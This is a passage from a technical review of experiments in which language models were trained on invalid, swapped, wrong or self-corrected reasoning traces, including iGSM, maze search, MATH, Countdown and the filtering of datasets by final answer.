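In standard iGSM problems, the quantity to find is always the last in the chain of dependencies, so a model can avoid unnecessary steps by working towards the end of the chain. In a further test, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original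 question.

The models had therefore learned to work towards the end of the chain to some extent. Yet over 90% of their traces contained nothing unnecessary, so that habit cannot fully explain how they choose their steps. Ye and colleagues could also usually predict from a model's internal state, before it had written anything, which quantities were necessary.

### Invalid traces after clean training

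Models trained only on valid traces also wrote invalid ones. The table shows results for the model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on clean traces, with 4,096 problems at each level.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid traces | All invalid traces | Invalid traces with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 49 | 41% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 810 | 32% |
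| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 2,361 | 32% |

On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. A model can therefore produce these flawed positives without flawed training data. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems move beyond the training range.

In the last column, the chance that an invalid trace reaches the right answer stays at about a third from 20 to 23 operations. This suggests that invalid traces account for more of the model's correct answers, as well as its wrong ones, simply because the model makes more mistakes.

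Many of these mistakes were harmless by luck. In 377 of the 750 traces, the first fault was a step that used the wrong inputs. In 234 of these, the wrong input or the result happened to have the right value, and in another 119 a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. For example, one trace adds 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of the number of its organs, but both are 0. Such coincidences are common because iGSM has only 23 possible values and zeros spread through multiplication. The 31.6% rate is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of mathematics.

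None of the 750 traces failed because of wrong arithmetic. Apart from the wrong inputs, most failures were traces the checker could not parse, such as one that used a capital U after defining only a lowercase u.

This model was also weaker than the original. On problems with 23 operations, it gave a correct answer with a valid trace 39.7% of the time, whereas Ye and colleagues reported 76.8%. Training it for twice as long raised the figure only to 41.3%. A model that matched the original results would probably write fewer invalid traces on these problems.

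### Swapped traces in mazes

Results for swapped traces were much more favourable on mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training trace recorded a search by A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising cell next. The trace records when the algorithm adds a cell to its list of cells to explore and when it finishes with that cell. A checker can replay these operations and reject any that break the rules, such as entering a wall or finishing with a cell that was never on the list.

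Valmeekam and colleagues trained their main models, which had about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One set of mazes, made with Wilson's algorithm, had no loops, and the other had randomly placed walls. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search written out in English. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a path, including mazes of two types it had not trained on.

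| Model and training mazes | Training traces | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch, Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| From scratch, random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 19.9 | 62.1 |
| From scratch, random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 29.0 | 95.4 |
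| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

In the models trained from scratch, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones on Wilson mazes and much better on mazes with random walls. Runs with different random seeds gave similar results. Training on swapped traces also worked far better than training without traces, unlike in iGSM.

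One possible explanation is that a search trace from any maze contains general information about the grid. It lists neighbouring cells and their distances thousands of times, so the model could learn how cells connect even if the walls belong to a different maze. A trace about canned peas contains no comparable information for a problem about counting lizards.

Correct traces are also harder to write, because the model has to simulate a long search of the particular maze and one mistake can make everything after it wrong. On the test mazes, the models trained on correct traces wrote malformed text in 31% to 36% of their traces, compared with 4% to 10% for the models trained on swapped traces. The models trained on swapped traces may therefore do better partly because their traces are easier to finish.

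The results for Qwen3-8B are less favourable. Training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%, but training on answers alone raised it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces again added nothing. Correct traces did help on mazes with long corridors, where they raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%. Valmeekam and colleagues consider the Qwen3-8B results largely consistent with their main findings because of the gain on Wilson mazes from training on swapped traces.

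Reinforcement learning with GRPO did not make the traces more valid. Afterward, the model trained from scratch on swapped Wilson traces solved 99.5% of Wilson mazes but still produced no valid traces. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### Mixing correct and swapped traces

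Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on sets of 50,000 Wilson mazes in which only some of the traces were swapped. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when the traces were all correct or all swapped. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

A more specific explanation for the dip is that a mixture of correct and swapped traces requires the model to learn two methods, with fewer examples of each. When every trace is correct, the model can copy the path from its trace, but when every trace is swapped, it has to recompute the path from the maze. If this is right, the dip might shrink with a larger dataset, but the experiment used only one size.

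When half the training traces were swapped, 81.2% of the model's correct solutions still had a valid trace. With three quarters swapped, this fell to 30.3%. The correct trace for a maze is always the same, whereas swapped traces vary widely, so they behave somewhat like random errors that partly average out.

### Answers that run ahead of traces

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* reports a middle phase of training in which models' answers are correct more often than their traces, even though every training trace is correct. The researchers trained small models from scratch on tasks such as comparing several people's heights, where the trace lists each person's height and the answer names the tallest. The tests used people whose heights were in the training data but who were not in any training comparison.

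The study measures an "unfaithfulness gap", the share of correct answers minus the share of outputs in which both the answer and the whole trace are correct. The gap was larger and lasted longer when the model had to compare or sort five items instead of three. If training stops too early, a model could therefore write invalid traces even though all its training examples were sound.

However, this gap measures trace validity, not faithfulness. Suppose the true heights are 65, 72 and 68, and the model writes 60, 72 and 68. Its trace is wrong, but choosing the largest written number still gives the right person. A model that made such errors would show a gap even if it always used its trace, and the gap could grow with the number of people because there are more heights to get wrong. In the sorting task, the gap can widen further because partly correct answers earn partial credit, while the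 combined measure requires the whole trace to match.

### Invalid traces and unfaithful traces

In the experiments with invalid traces, the trace relates to the answer in several ways. When a model sets everything to 0 in a trace about canned peas and then answers 7, the written steps clearly did not produce the answer. When a model uses the number of an owl's cells in place of the number of its organs, the trace is also invalid, but the model may have calculated its answer exactly that way.

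The opposite mismatch occurs in mazes. In 8.2% of the outputs from the model trained on correct Wilson traces, the trace followed the rules of A*, but the model gave a different path from the one the search had found.

Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. Changing a value in the trace of a model trained on swapped traces should not change its answer. The effect of the same change is harder to predict for a model trained on shuffled traces, and testing it would show whether the model takes values from the scrambled passage.

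### Whether the content of a trace matters

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the maze results to argue against treating traces as a record of reasoning. They suggest that traces may improve accuracy by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means. They also describe question-answering experiments in which existing models learned more from incorrect traces with correct answers than from correct traces, and cite Li and colleagues' results with corrupted digits.

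The iGSM results are hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency is enough. Training only on swapped traces is as consistent as training only on correct ones, but accuracy was 19.9% with swapped traces and 98.8% with correct ones at 15 operations, and 16.5% and 83.3% at 20. Li and colleagues' results also give the idea limited support, since shuffling all the steps in long traces did far more damage than changing most of the digits.

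Traces don't seem to help simply by giving the model more computation before it answers, since swapped traces in iGSM supplied plenty of extra tokens and did not help. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared shorter and longer responses in which the same finished model followed the same plan on the same problem. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer responses were 0.5 points less accurate on average. Where longer responses did help, the useful additions were mostly checks. In a separate test, rewriting a trace in fuller prose raised accuracy slightly, but meaningless filler of the same length gave none of that gain. These tests concern how models use text, not how they learn from it, but they also suggest that content matters more than length.

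Puduppully and colleagues propose an explanation for the difference between mazes and iGSM. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on the same grid, whereas the harder iGSM problems require more sequential steps. A model may not need a meaningful trace until a problem requires more sequential steps than it can carry out internally. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* gives an example in which the model must follow a chain of two or three relations between entities. On new chains, the model trained without traces scored 0%, while the model trained with correct traces scored 100%.

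Mazes that require longer searches would test this explanation, but Valmeekam and colleagues tried them only on a model trained with correct traces. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on searches within the training range to 16.2% on the longest ones, where only about half of its correct solutions had valid traces. If the explanation is right, a model trained on swapped traces should do even worse on those mazes.

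## Fine-tuning on solutions that models got wrong

In most of the experiments so far, experimenters chose where to put the errors and how often. When models fail on their own, their errors cluster on hard problems and often leave much of the solution correct.

Chandra and colleagues also reproduce a failed solution to the course-choosing problem, written by the same model that reached the correct total of nine by luck. The solution correctly divides the programs into those with both mathematics courses, those with only algebra and those with only geometry. It then counts six ways to pick two courses from three, when there are only three ways, and gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15. Filtering by final answer keeps the lucky solution and discards the failed one, even though the failed one is the better guide to the problem.

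Chandra and colleagues also checked 40 solutions by hand, ten with right answers and ten with wrong answers from each of two models. Thirteen of the 20 solutions with wrong answers had only minor problems, and six of the 20 with right answers had wrong reasoning. The sample is small, but it suggests that sorting solutions by answer only roughly separates good reasoning from bad.

Developers can also accidentally add flawed reasoning with right answers to training data. When a model fails a problem, some developers follow STaR and show it the answer, then ask it to justify that answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on its own traces produced this way sharply lowered its accuracy, even though the traces pass a filter for correct answers.

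### Human, correct and wrong solutions

To test whether failed solutions are useful training data, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each training problem. Where possible, they randomly picked one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, on those with wrong answers, or on the human solutions published with the problems.

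The tasks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human solutions. The table gives the best test accuracy reached during training, in percent.

| Task | Model | Human | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
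| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

In every row with a human set, fine-tuning on a model's wrong solutions led to higher scores than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people. This ranking is reliable for Gemma-2-2B on MATH. Over five runs with different seeds, the average scores were 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with the model's wrong solutions and 22.3% with its correct ones, and the runs varied by less than a percentage point.

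Reporting the best score during training can overstate the benefit of a training set whose results fluctuate. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best score was 23% with wrong model-written solutions and 19% with human ones, but the averages were 15% and 17%. Model-written solutions also gave no advantage when the model being fine-tuned already did well on the task. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53% of the MATH problems before fine-tuning, and its best scores were 56% with human solutions, 53% with wrong model-written ones and 52% with correct ones.

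The human solutions differ from the wrong ones in who wrote them as well as in correctness. Comparing the two model-written sets removes the first difference, and training on the correct solutions still usually gives better results. The gap is largest on Countdown, at 16 to 20 points. A failed Countdown attempt can contain perfect arithmetic and still demonstrate stopping at an expression that misses the target. For example, one problem asks for 57 using 50, 42, 63 and 86. A correct answer is (86 − 50) + 63 − 42, but the failed solution that Chandra and colleagues reproduce ends with an expression equal to 31.

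Even so, fine-tuning on the wrong Countdown solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 0% to 16%. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 6% when given four worked examples in its prompt. Chandra and colleagues kept only wrong solutions that obeyed the rules of the game, so the model could at least learn the rules and the format from them.

GSM8K is the only task on which training on wrong solutions worked slightly better than training on correct ones, but the two sets cover different problems. The 27-billion-parameter teacher produced a correct solution for 6,913 of the 7,473 training problems and a wrong one for 594, so Chandra and colleagues cut every set to 594. The 560 problems without a correct solution could make up nearly all of the wrong set. If so, almost all the problems in the wrong set were ones the teacher never solved, while those in the other sets were mostly easy.

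### Adding worse and worse traces

Solutions that models get wrong on their own contain an unknown amount of good reasoning. To vary that amount, Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-27B-IT for solutions in which every step was wrong. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 instead of 3.

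They mixed these traces with correct ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures.

| Share of fully flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

With 25% flawed traces, the model's accuracy fell by five points, the largest drop between any two neighbouring mixtures. Chandra and colleagues still conclude that the model tolerates this share of flawed traces, because its accuracy was about the same as with human solutions. At 50% the model did worse than with human solutions, and at 100% it did worse than before training, when it solved 12% of the problems.

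Fine-tuning on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, close to the result for the mixture with one flawed trace in four. This fits the hand-checked sample, in which most wrong solutions were largely sound. However, the mixture concentrates its errors in a few traces, while every ordinary wrong solution contains at least one error, so the similar results do not mean that a quarter of the steps in ordinary wrong solutions are wrong.

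### Text close to the model's own

Chandra and colleagues explain the advantage of model-written solutions over human ones partly by the text being more familiar to the student. At the start of training on MATH, the student's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on correct solutions from a larger model of the same family, and 0.58 on that model's wrong solutions. The larger model's text was therefore easier for the student to predict, whether or not the answer was right.

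To test this explanation, they had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the reasoning. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% on MATH and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, the highest scores of any set. On MBPP, training on paraphrases gave scores 5 to 18 points higher than training on the original human programs. Since the paraphrases keep the solutions correct, wording alone can evidently make a large difference.

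It is less clear that paraphrasing helps because it brings the text closer to the student's own. Paraphrasing the human MATH solutions lowered their perplexity, a measure of how badly the student predicts them, only from 4.00 to 3.87. This is a drop in loss per token of about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the gap in starting loss between human and model-written solutions. Yet paraphrasing closed half of the accuracy gap for the smaller model and more than closed it for the larger one. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase also explains the calculation more fully and adds a closing line in the answer format specified in the prompt, so some of the gain could come from format.

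Low training loss is an unreliable sign of good training data in other work too. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares traces from two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on the DeepSeek traces had a much lower training loss than those trained on the gpt-oss traces, but did worse on reasoning tests.

The flawed mixtures all had starting losses between 0.55 and 0.59, so they were about equally familiar to the student, but accuracy ranged from 18% down to 8%. So although familiarity can help explain why training on a model's wrong solutions works better than training on correct human ones, it cannot explain the differences between training on right and wrong solutions from the same model.

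### What dataset builders found when they filtered

OpenThoughts, a project that publishes training data for reasoning models, has tested whether filtering solutions by answer helps. The project removed unverified solutions from an early release of 114,000 examples. For a later release, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared several filters in *OpenThoughts*, using 63,200 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to maths problems. After applying each filter, they sampled 31,600 of the remaining solutions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

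Fine-tuning on randomly selected solutions averaged 64.8% on three maths tests, while fine-tuning on solutions that a GPT model had verified averaged 61.4%. Across all eight tests of maths, code and science, the averages were 41.6% and 40.0%. Other filters did best on code and science data, but none beat using every solution by enough to justify the loss of examples. Guha and colleagues therefore dropped answer filtering.

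*OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) reports a larger difference for competitive programming, where unit tests determine whether a solution is correct. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal numbers of passing and failing solutions.

| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failing | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |

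They also found that the failing solutions covered harder questions than the passing ones.

Filtering out incorrect solutions sometimes helps. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on generated code, doing this before a second stage of training raised first-attempt accuracy on three benchmarks but hardly changed how many problems the model solved when given many attempts. The comparison did not hold the amount of training fixed, so it does not isolate the effect of the incorrect solutions.

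*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking figures in favour of keeping wrong traces. It introduces a method for making reasoning models write less. The model first writes traces for 1,000 difficult problems. The method then finds how much of each trace a second model, without long reasoning, needs to reach the right answer, and keeps only that part for training. Fan and colleagues compared training on all 1,000 traces with training on the 421 that had correct answers.

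| Training traces | AIME25 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 with correct answers | 43.3% | 33.3% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the process matters more than the outcome, but their evidence is weak. Each test is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be if the model had answered each problem once.

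In their main results, which average 16 answers per problem, what appears to be the same model trained on all the traces scored 59.4% on AIME25 and 32.7% on HMMT25. The HMMT25 score is about 20 points below the one in the comparison and slightly below the score for the correct-only set. Evaluations of one method can therefore differ by as much as the effect that Fan and colleagues attribute to filtering.

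### Lost problems, fewer examples and shorter traces

Besides reducing the share of wrong solutions, an answer filter removes problems that the teacher cannot solve, leaves fewer examples and tends to discard long attempts. The comparisons control for these changes to different degrees. In each row of the table, the same teacher or teachers wrote both sets.

| Comparison | Same number of traces | Same problems | Result with wrong or unfiltered traces |
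|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown | Yes | Probably | 16 to 20 points lower |
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH, Gemma-2-2B | Nearly | Partly | 4 points lower |
| Chandra and colleagues, GSM8K | Yes | Probably few | 1 to 2 points higher |
| Guha and colleagues, maths tests | Yes | No | 3.4 points higher |
| *OpenCodeReasoning*, LiveCodeBench | Yes | No | 5.3 points higher |
| Fan and colleagues | No | No | 6.7 and 20 points higher |

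Training on correct solutions works better than training on wrong or unfiltered ones when the two sets share many of their problems, and worse when the wrong or unfiltered set includes harder problems. This suggests that much of the benefit of keeping wrong solutions comes from keeping hard problems. Dropping problems can hurt even when no wrong solutions are involved. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), every training trace had a correct answer, but keeping only the problems that two teachers had both solved lowered the students' average accuracy. This removed only 12.7% of the larger teacher's examples.

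*In Good GRACEs* (2025) compares training on filtered and unfiltered solutions while keeping most of the problems. The experimenters sampled 16 solutions per problem. For the filtered set, they removed the wrong ones and repeated the correct ones until there were 16 again, so a problem dropped out only if all 16 solutions were wrong. The students, small Llama models tested on GSM8K, still did worse with filtering. The loss of hard problems is a less likely cause here, but the repetition left less variety in the filtered set. Replacing the wrong solutions with new correct ones would separate the value of variety from the value of the wrong solutions.

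Length seems to explain less, at least in Guha and colleagues' data. Choosing the shortest solutions gave 63.7% on the maths tests, only 1.1 points below random selection, whereas verification lowered the score by 3.4 points. Fan and colleagues argue that their filter mainly removed long attempts at difficult problems. They write that trace lengths varied far more in the full set than in the correct-only set, but the caption of the matching figure describes a comparison with traces from DeepSeek.

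In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve maths problems, took equal numbers of correct and wrong traces, and fine-tuned five models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on each set. They discarded traces of more than 8,192 tokens, which limited the difference in length between the sets. On maths tests, the models averaged 50.4% after training on correct traces and 49.8% after training on wrong ones. But on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, they scored 12 points higher after training on wrong traces.

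When the training problems came from MMLU instead, models trained on correct traces scored 2.4 points higher on the general tests, and those trained on wrong traces scored 2.0 points higher on maths. Correct traces thus helped slightly more on the kind of problem the models had practised, while wrong traces helped more on other kinds. Tian and colleagues think that wrong traces are more varied and so keep a model from overfitting during 20 passes through the data. They balanced the sets by number of traces, so the wrong traces may again come from harder problems.

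Failed attempts could also teach useful habits. Fan and colleagues suggest that they show how to break a problem down, check intermediate results and correct mistakes. In line with this, the models that Tian and colleagues trained on wrong maths traces used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often than those trained on correct ones. Neither study compares wrong traces that contain these habits with ones that don't, so the habits are only one of several possible reasons why training on wrong traces can help.

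### A case where wrong traces ruined the model

In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), Kabra, Jha and Reddy found that fine-tuning on wrong traces gave very poor results. They had a reasoning model answer questions from SQuAD-v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its traces and tested the new model on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes.

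One BBQ passage describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable with the phone. The ambiguous version does not include this information, so the correct answer is "Not in background". The clear version states that the grandson was struggling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the three kinds of stereotype.

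| Training traces | Age, ambiguous | Age, clear | Nationality, ambiguous | Nationality, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 77.8 | 15.3 | 68.8 |
| Correct only | 70.0 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 94.5 |
| All | 54.4 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Wrong only | 15.5 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Fine-tuning on wrong traces barely changed the model's scores on ambiguous questions but left it largely unable to answer clear ones. Kabra and colleagues do not give the sizes of the three sets of traces. A difference in size is unlikely to be the cause, because a model fine-tuned on a fifth of the correct traces scored 83.0% on the age questions overall, compared with 84.5% for one fine-tuned on all the correct traces.

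More likely, the model failed because the errors in its training traces were systematic. Wrong traces on unanswerable SQuAD questions end in an answer, while those on answerable questions end in either a wrong answer or the conclusion that the passage contains no answer. A model that learned this pattern would fail both kinds of BBQ question, as this one did. Cho's LLaMA 2, which fell below chance after training on false explanations, may have failed for a similar reason.

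These traces are also short. In the examples Kabra and colleagues print, the reasoning consists of a few sentences identifying the relevant passage and drawing a conclusion from it. If that inference is wrong, little else in the trace is worth learning, whereas a failed competition solution may contain pages of correct algebra. The test also used a different task from the training, so the result does not show how much wrong traces would harm reading comprehension itself.

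Outside reading comprehension, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that low-quality solutions broadly harmed generalisation, while verified long traces improved it across subjects. The effect of a failed solution probably depends on how much correct work surrounds the error and whether the same error recurs across the training set.

### Where the natural errors fall

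None of these studies measures how early the first error occurs in the failed solutions or how many later steps rely on it. Chandra and colleagues mark individual steps as right or wrong in their printed examples, but their counts only separate failed traces with minor problems from those that are fully incorrect.

Tian and colleagues used another model to label the type of error in each wrong trace. Of the 3,660 maths traces, it labelled 2,599 as "evaluation system", 435 as errors of understanding, 195 as errors of logic and 27 as errors of calculation. If "evaluation system" refers to faults in checking the answer, many of the traces marked wrong may be sound. The small number of calculation errors also suggests that traces with random digits poorly represent how a capable model fails at maths.

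The printed examples show how much the position of the error can vary. In one problem, someone divides 24 kilos of sugar among four bags and loses half of one bag. The solution is correct until the last step, where it counts the three intact bags at 3 kilos each instead of 6 and gets 12 instead of 21. In another, which evaluates a long nested sum, the second line is already wrong and the rest of the solution builds on it. A training set of failed solutions mixes late errors with early ones that propagate, so one cannot tell from its overall effect on accuracy which kind does the harm.

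## Training on mistakes followed by corrections

Most failed solutions contain mistakes but no examples of recovering from them. A developer can add a correction to the trace directly after the mistake. Imitation learning theory gives some reason to expect this to help, as long as the mistakes in the data resemble the model's own.

### Mistakes that the trace takes back at once

In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested this on iGSM, the synthetic school problems whose steps a program can check. Models most often fail these problems by starting on a quantity before they have worked out the values it depends on. Retry data reproduces that mistake. Before each step of a correct solution, a program inserts, with probability p, the name of a quantity that can't be calculated yet, followed by a marker that means "go back".

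In the problem about Newt Nook's lizards, a training solution might start to define the total number of animals, go back, then define the number of gila monsters. The program can insert several mistakes in a row, so the average number of mistakes per step is p/(1 − p), or one every four steps at p = 0.2 and one every step at p = 0.5. Each wrong step ends before it reaches a number, so no false value enters the calculation.

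Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch, using the same number of tokens at every retry rate. Solutions with retries are longer, so models trained at higher rates saw fewer problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step passed the checker, so the score measures trace validity as well as answer accuracy.

The table gives percentage scores on the longest test problems, which had 23 operations for models trained on up to 15, and 32 for models trained on up to 21. The problem text came before the question ("text first") or after it ("question first"). The last two columns give averages over all the tests, including easier ones.

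| Retry rate p | 23 operations, text first | 23, question first | 32, text first | 32, question first | All tests | All tests, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 91.8 | – |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 96.4 | – |
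| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Models trained on clean solutions already scored above 99% on problems of the lengths they had practised, so nearly all the improvement is on longer problems. Each score is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating text, which makes small differences unreliable. But the overall average rises with every increase in the retry rate, and scores on all four sets of long problems improve by at least eight points at p = 0.5.

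### Why the models rarely copied the mistakes

Even without masking, the models rarely reproduced the inserted mistakes, for the same reason that random digits do little harm. At p = 0.2, a correct step comes next 80% of the time. For p = 0.5, Ye and colleagues give an example with two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. Each correct continuation has a probability of 0.25, and each wrong one about 0.06.

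Models trained at p = 0.2 went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on the problems they solved, even the long ones. At p = 0.5 they went back two to four times per problem, compared with about once per step in their training data. Masking the mistakes made models go back less often at p = 0.5, but it changed the average score by no more than 0.2 points.

Because the model rarely retries, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting mistakes. At p = 0.2, the score rose by 14 points on 23-operation problems with the text first. Up to 0.3 retries per problem could explain that gain if about half of them rescued a solution that would otherwise have failed. But retry data could also improve the first attempt, because every inserted mistake is a labelled example of a quantity that is not ready to be computed. Ye and colleagues did not separate the two effects. Blocking the "go back"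 marker during the test would show how much of the gain depends on using it.

### Detection without correction

Ye and colleagues also tried to get models trained only on error-free solutions to recover from mistakes. After the model named a quantity, a small classifier attached to its internal state could predict with 99% accuracy whether that quantity could be calculated yet. They ran the classifier as the model wrote, deleting any sentence it flagged as a mistake and having the model try again, up to ten times per solution. This raised the score on 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%.

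The 99% figure covers all the quantities in a problem, most of which the model would never have chosen at that point. When the model made a mistake, the classifier caught it only about 60% of the time. A model tends to make mistakes where its internal state wrongly favours a step, so its own mistakes are harder to detect from that state than random ones. A perfect detector improved the scores much more than the classifier did.

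Correction was harder to add. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the clean models on retry data with p = 0.2, comparing low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with fine-tuning all the weights. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Training | Average score | Average score, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions only | 91.8 | – |
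| Clean solutions, then smallest LoRA update | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Clean solutions, then largest LoRA update | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Clean solutions, then all weights | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 96.3 |

The smallest update made the model worse, and masking prevented most of the decline. This suggests that with so few trainable weights, the model learned to write the mistakes but not to recover from them.

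Ye and colleagues recommend including corrections in pretraining and strongly discourage teaching error correction by fine-tuning, but their results support a narrower claim. Fine-tuning with LoRA failed, while fine-tuning all the weights worked. Full fine-tuning took as many tokens as the original pretraining and did about as well as training on retry data from the start for the same total number of tokens. The LoRA updates changed only the input embeddings and part of the attention weights, so the failure may depend on which weights stayed frozen as well as on the size of the update.

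### A later step as a fake mistake

In ordinary mathematics, no program can list the steps that would be premature, so Ye and colleagues tried a substitute that doesn't require understanding the problem. At each point, the program picks a random step from later in the same solution, writes its opening words, and then retracts them. Some of these inserted steps are not mistakes, because solution steps can often come in more than one order. A second version picks any quantity in the problem that the solution has not yet used.

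| Retry rate p | True mistakes | A later step | Any unused quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 88.9 |

Taking back a later step is an easy substitute for taking back a true mistake, and it worked almost as well up to p = 0.2. At p = 0.5, the average score fell far below the 91.8% for clean training, so the rate has to stay low. The score was still only 73.1% with masking, so the model's copying of the fake mistakes is probably not the main cause of the drop. More likely, the traces take back so many valid steps that the model cannot learn when it needs to go back.

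### Corrections that did not transfer

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports much less success with a similar kind of training on existing models. The researchers fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, where each move had to fill a cell with only one possible number.

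A program creates each example by inserting a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before a correct step. For 1234 × 5678, a trace might contain 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, then the announcement, then the same addition with the correct result, 96,252. The researchers masked the wrong step, so the model trained only on the announcement and the correction. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned only on traces without inserted mistakes.

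On multiplication, the corrections raised accuracy by less than five points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about ten points and Gemma gained nothing.

To measure recovery, the researchers cut off each trace right after its first mistake and had the model continue. The program inserted some of the mistakes. Others came from the copy trained on clean traces, whose mistakes stand in for the model's natural errors. On Sudoku, Qwen announced 94% of the inserted mistakes but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma announced 83% of the inserted mistakes and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, announcing 100% of the inserted mistakes and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the inserted mistakes and only 40% of the natural ones.

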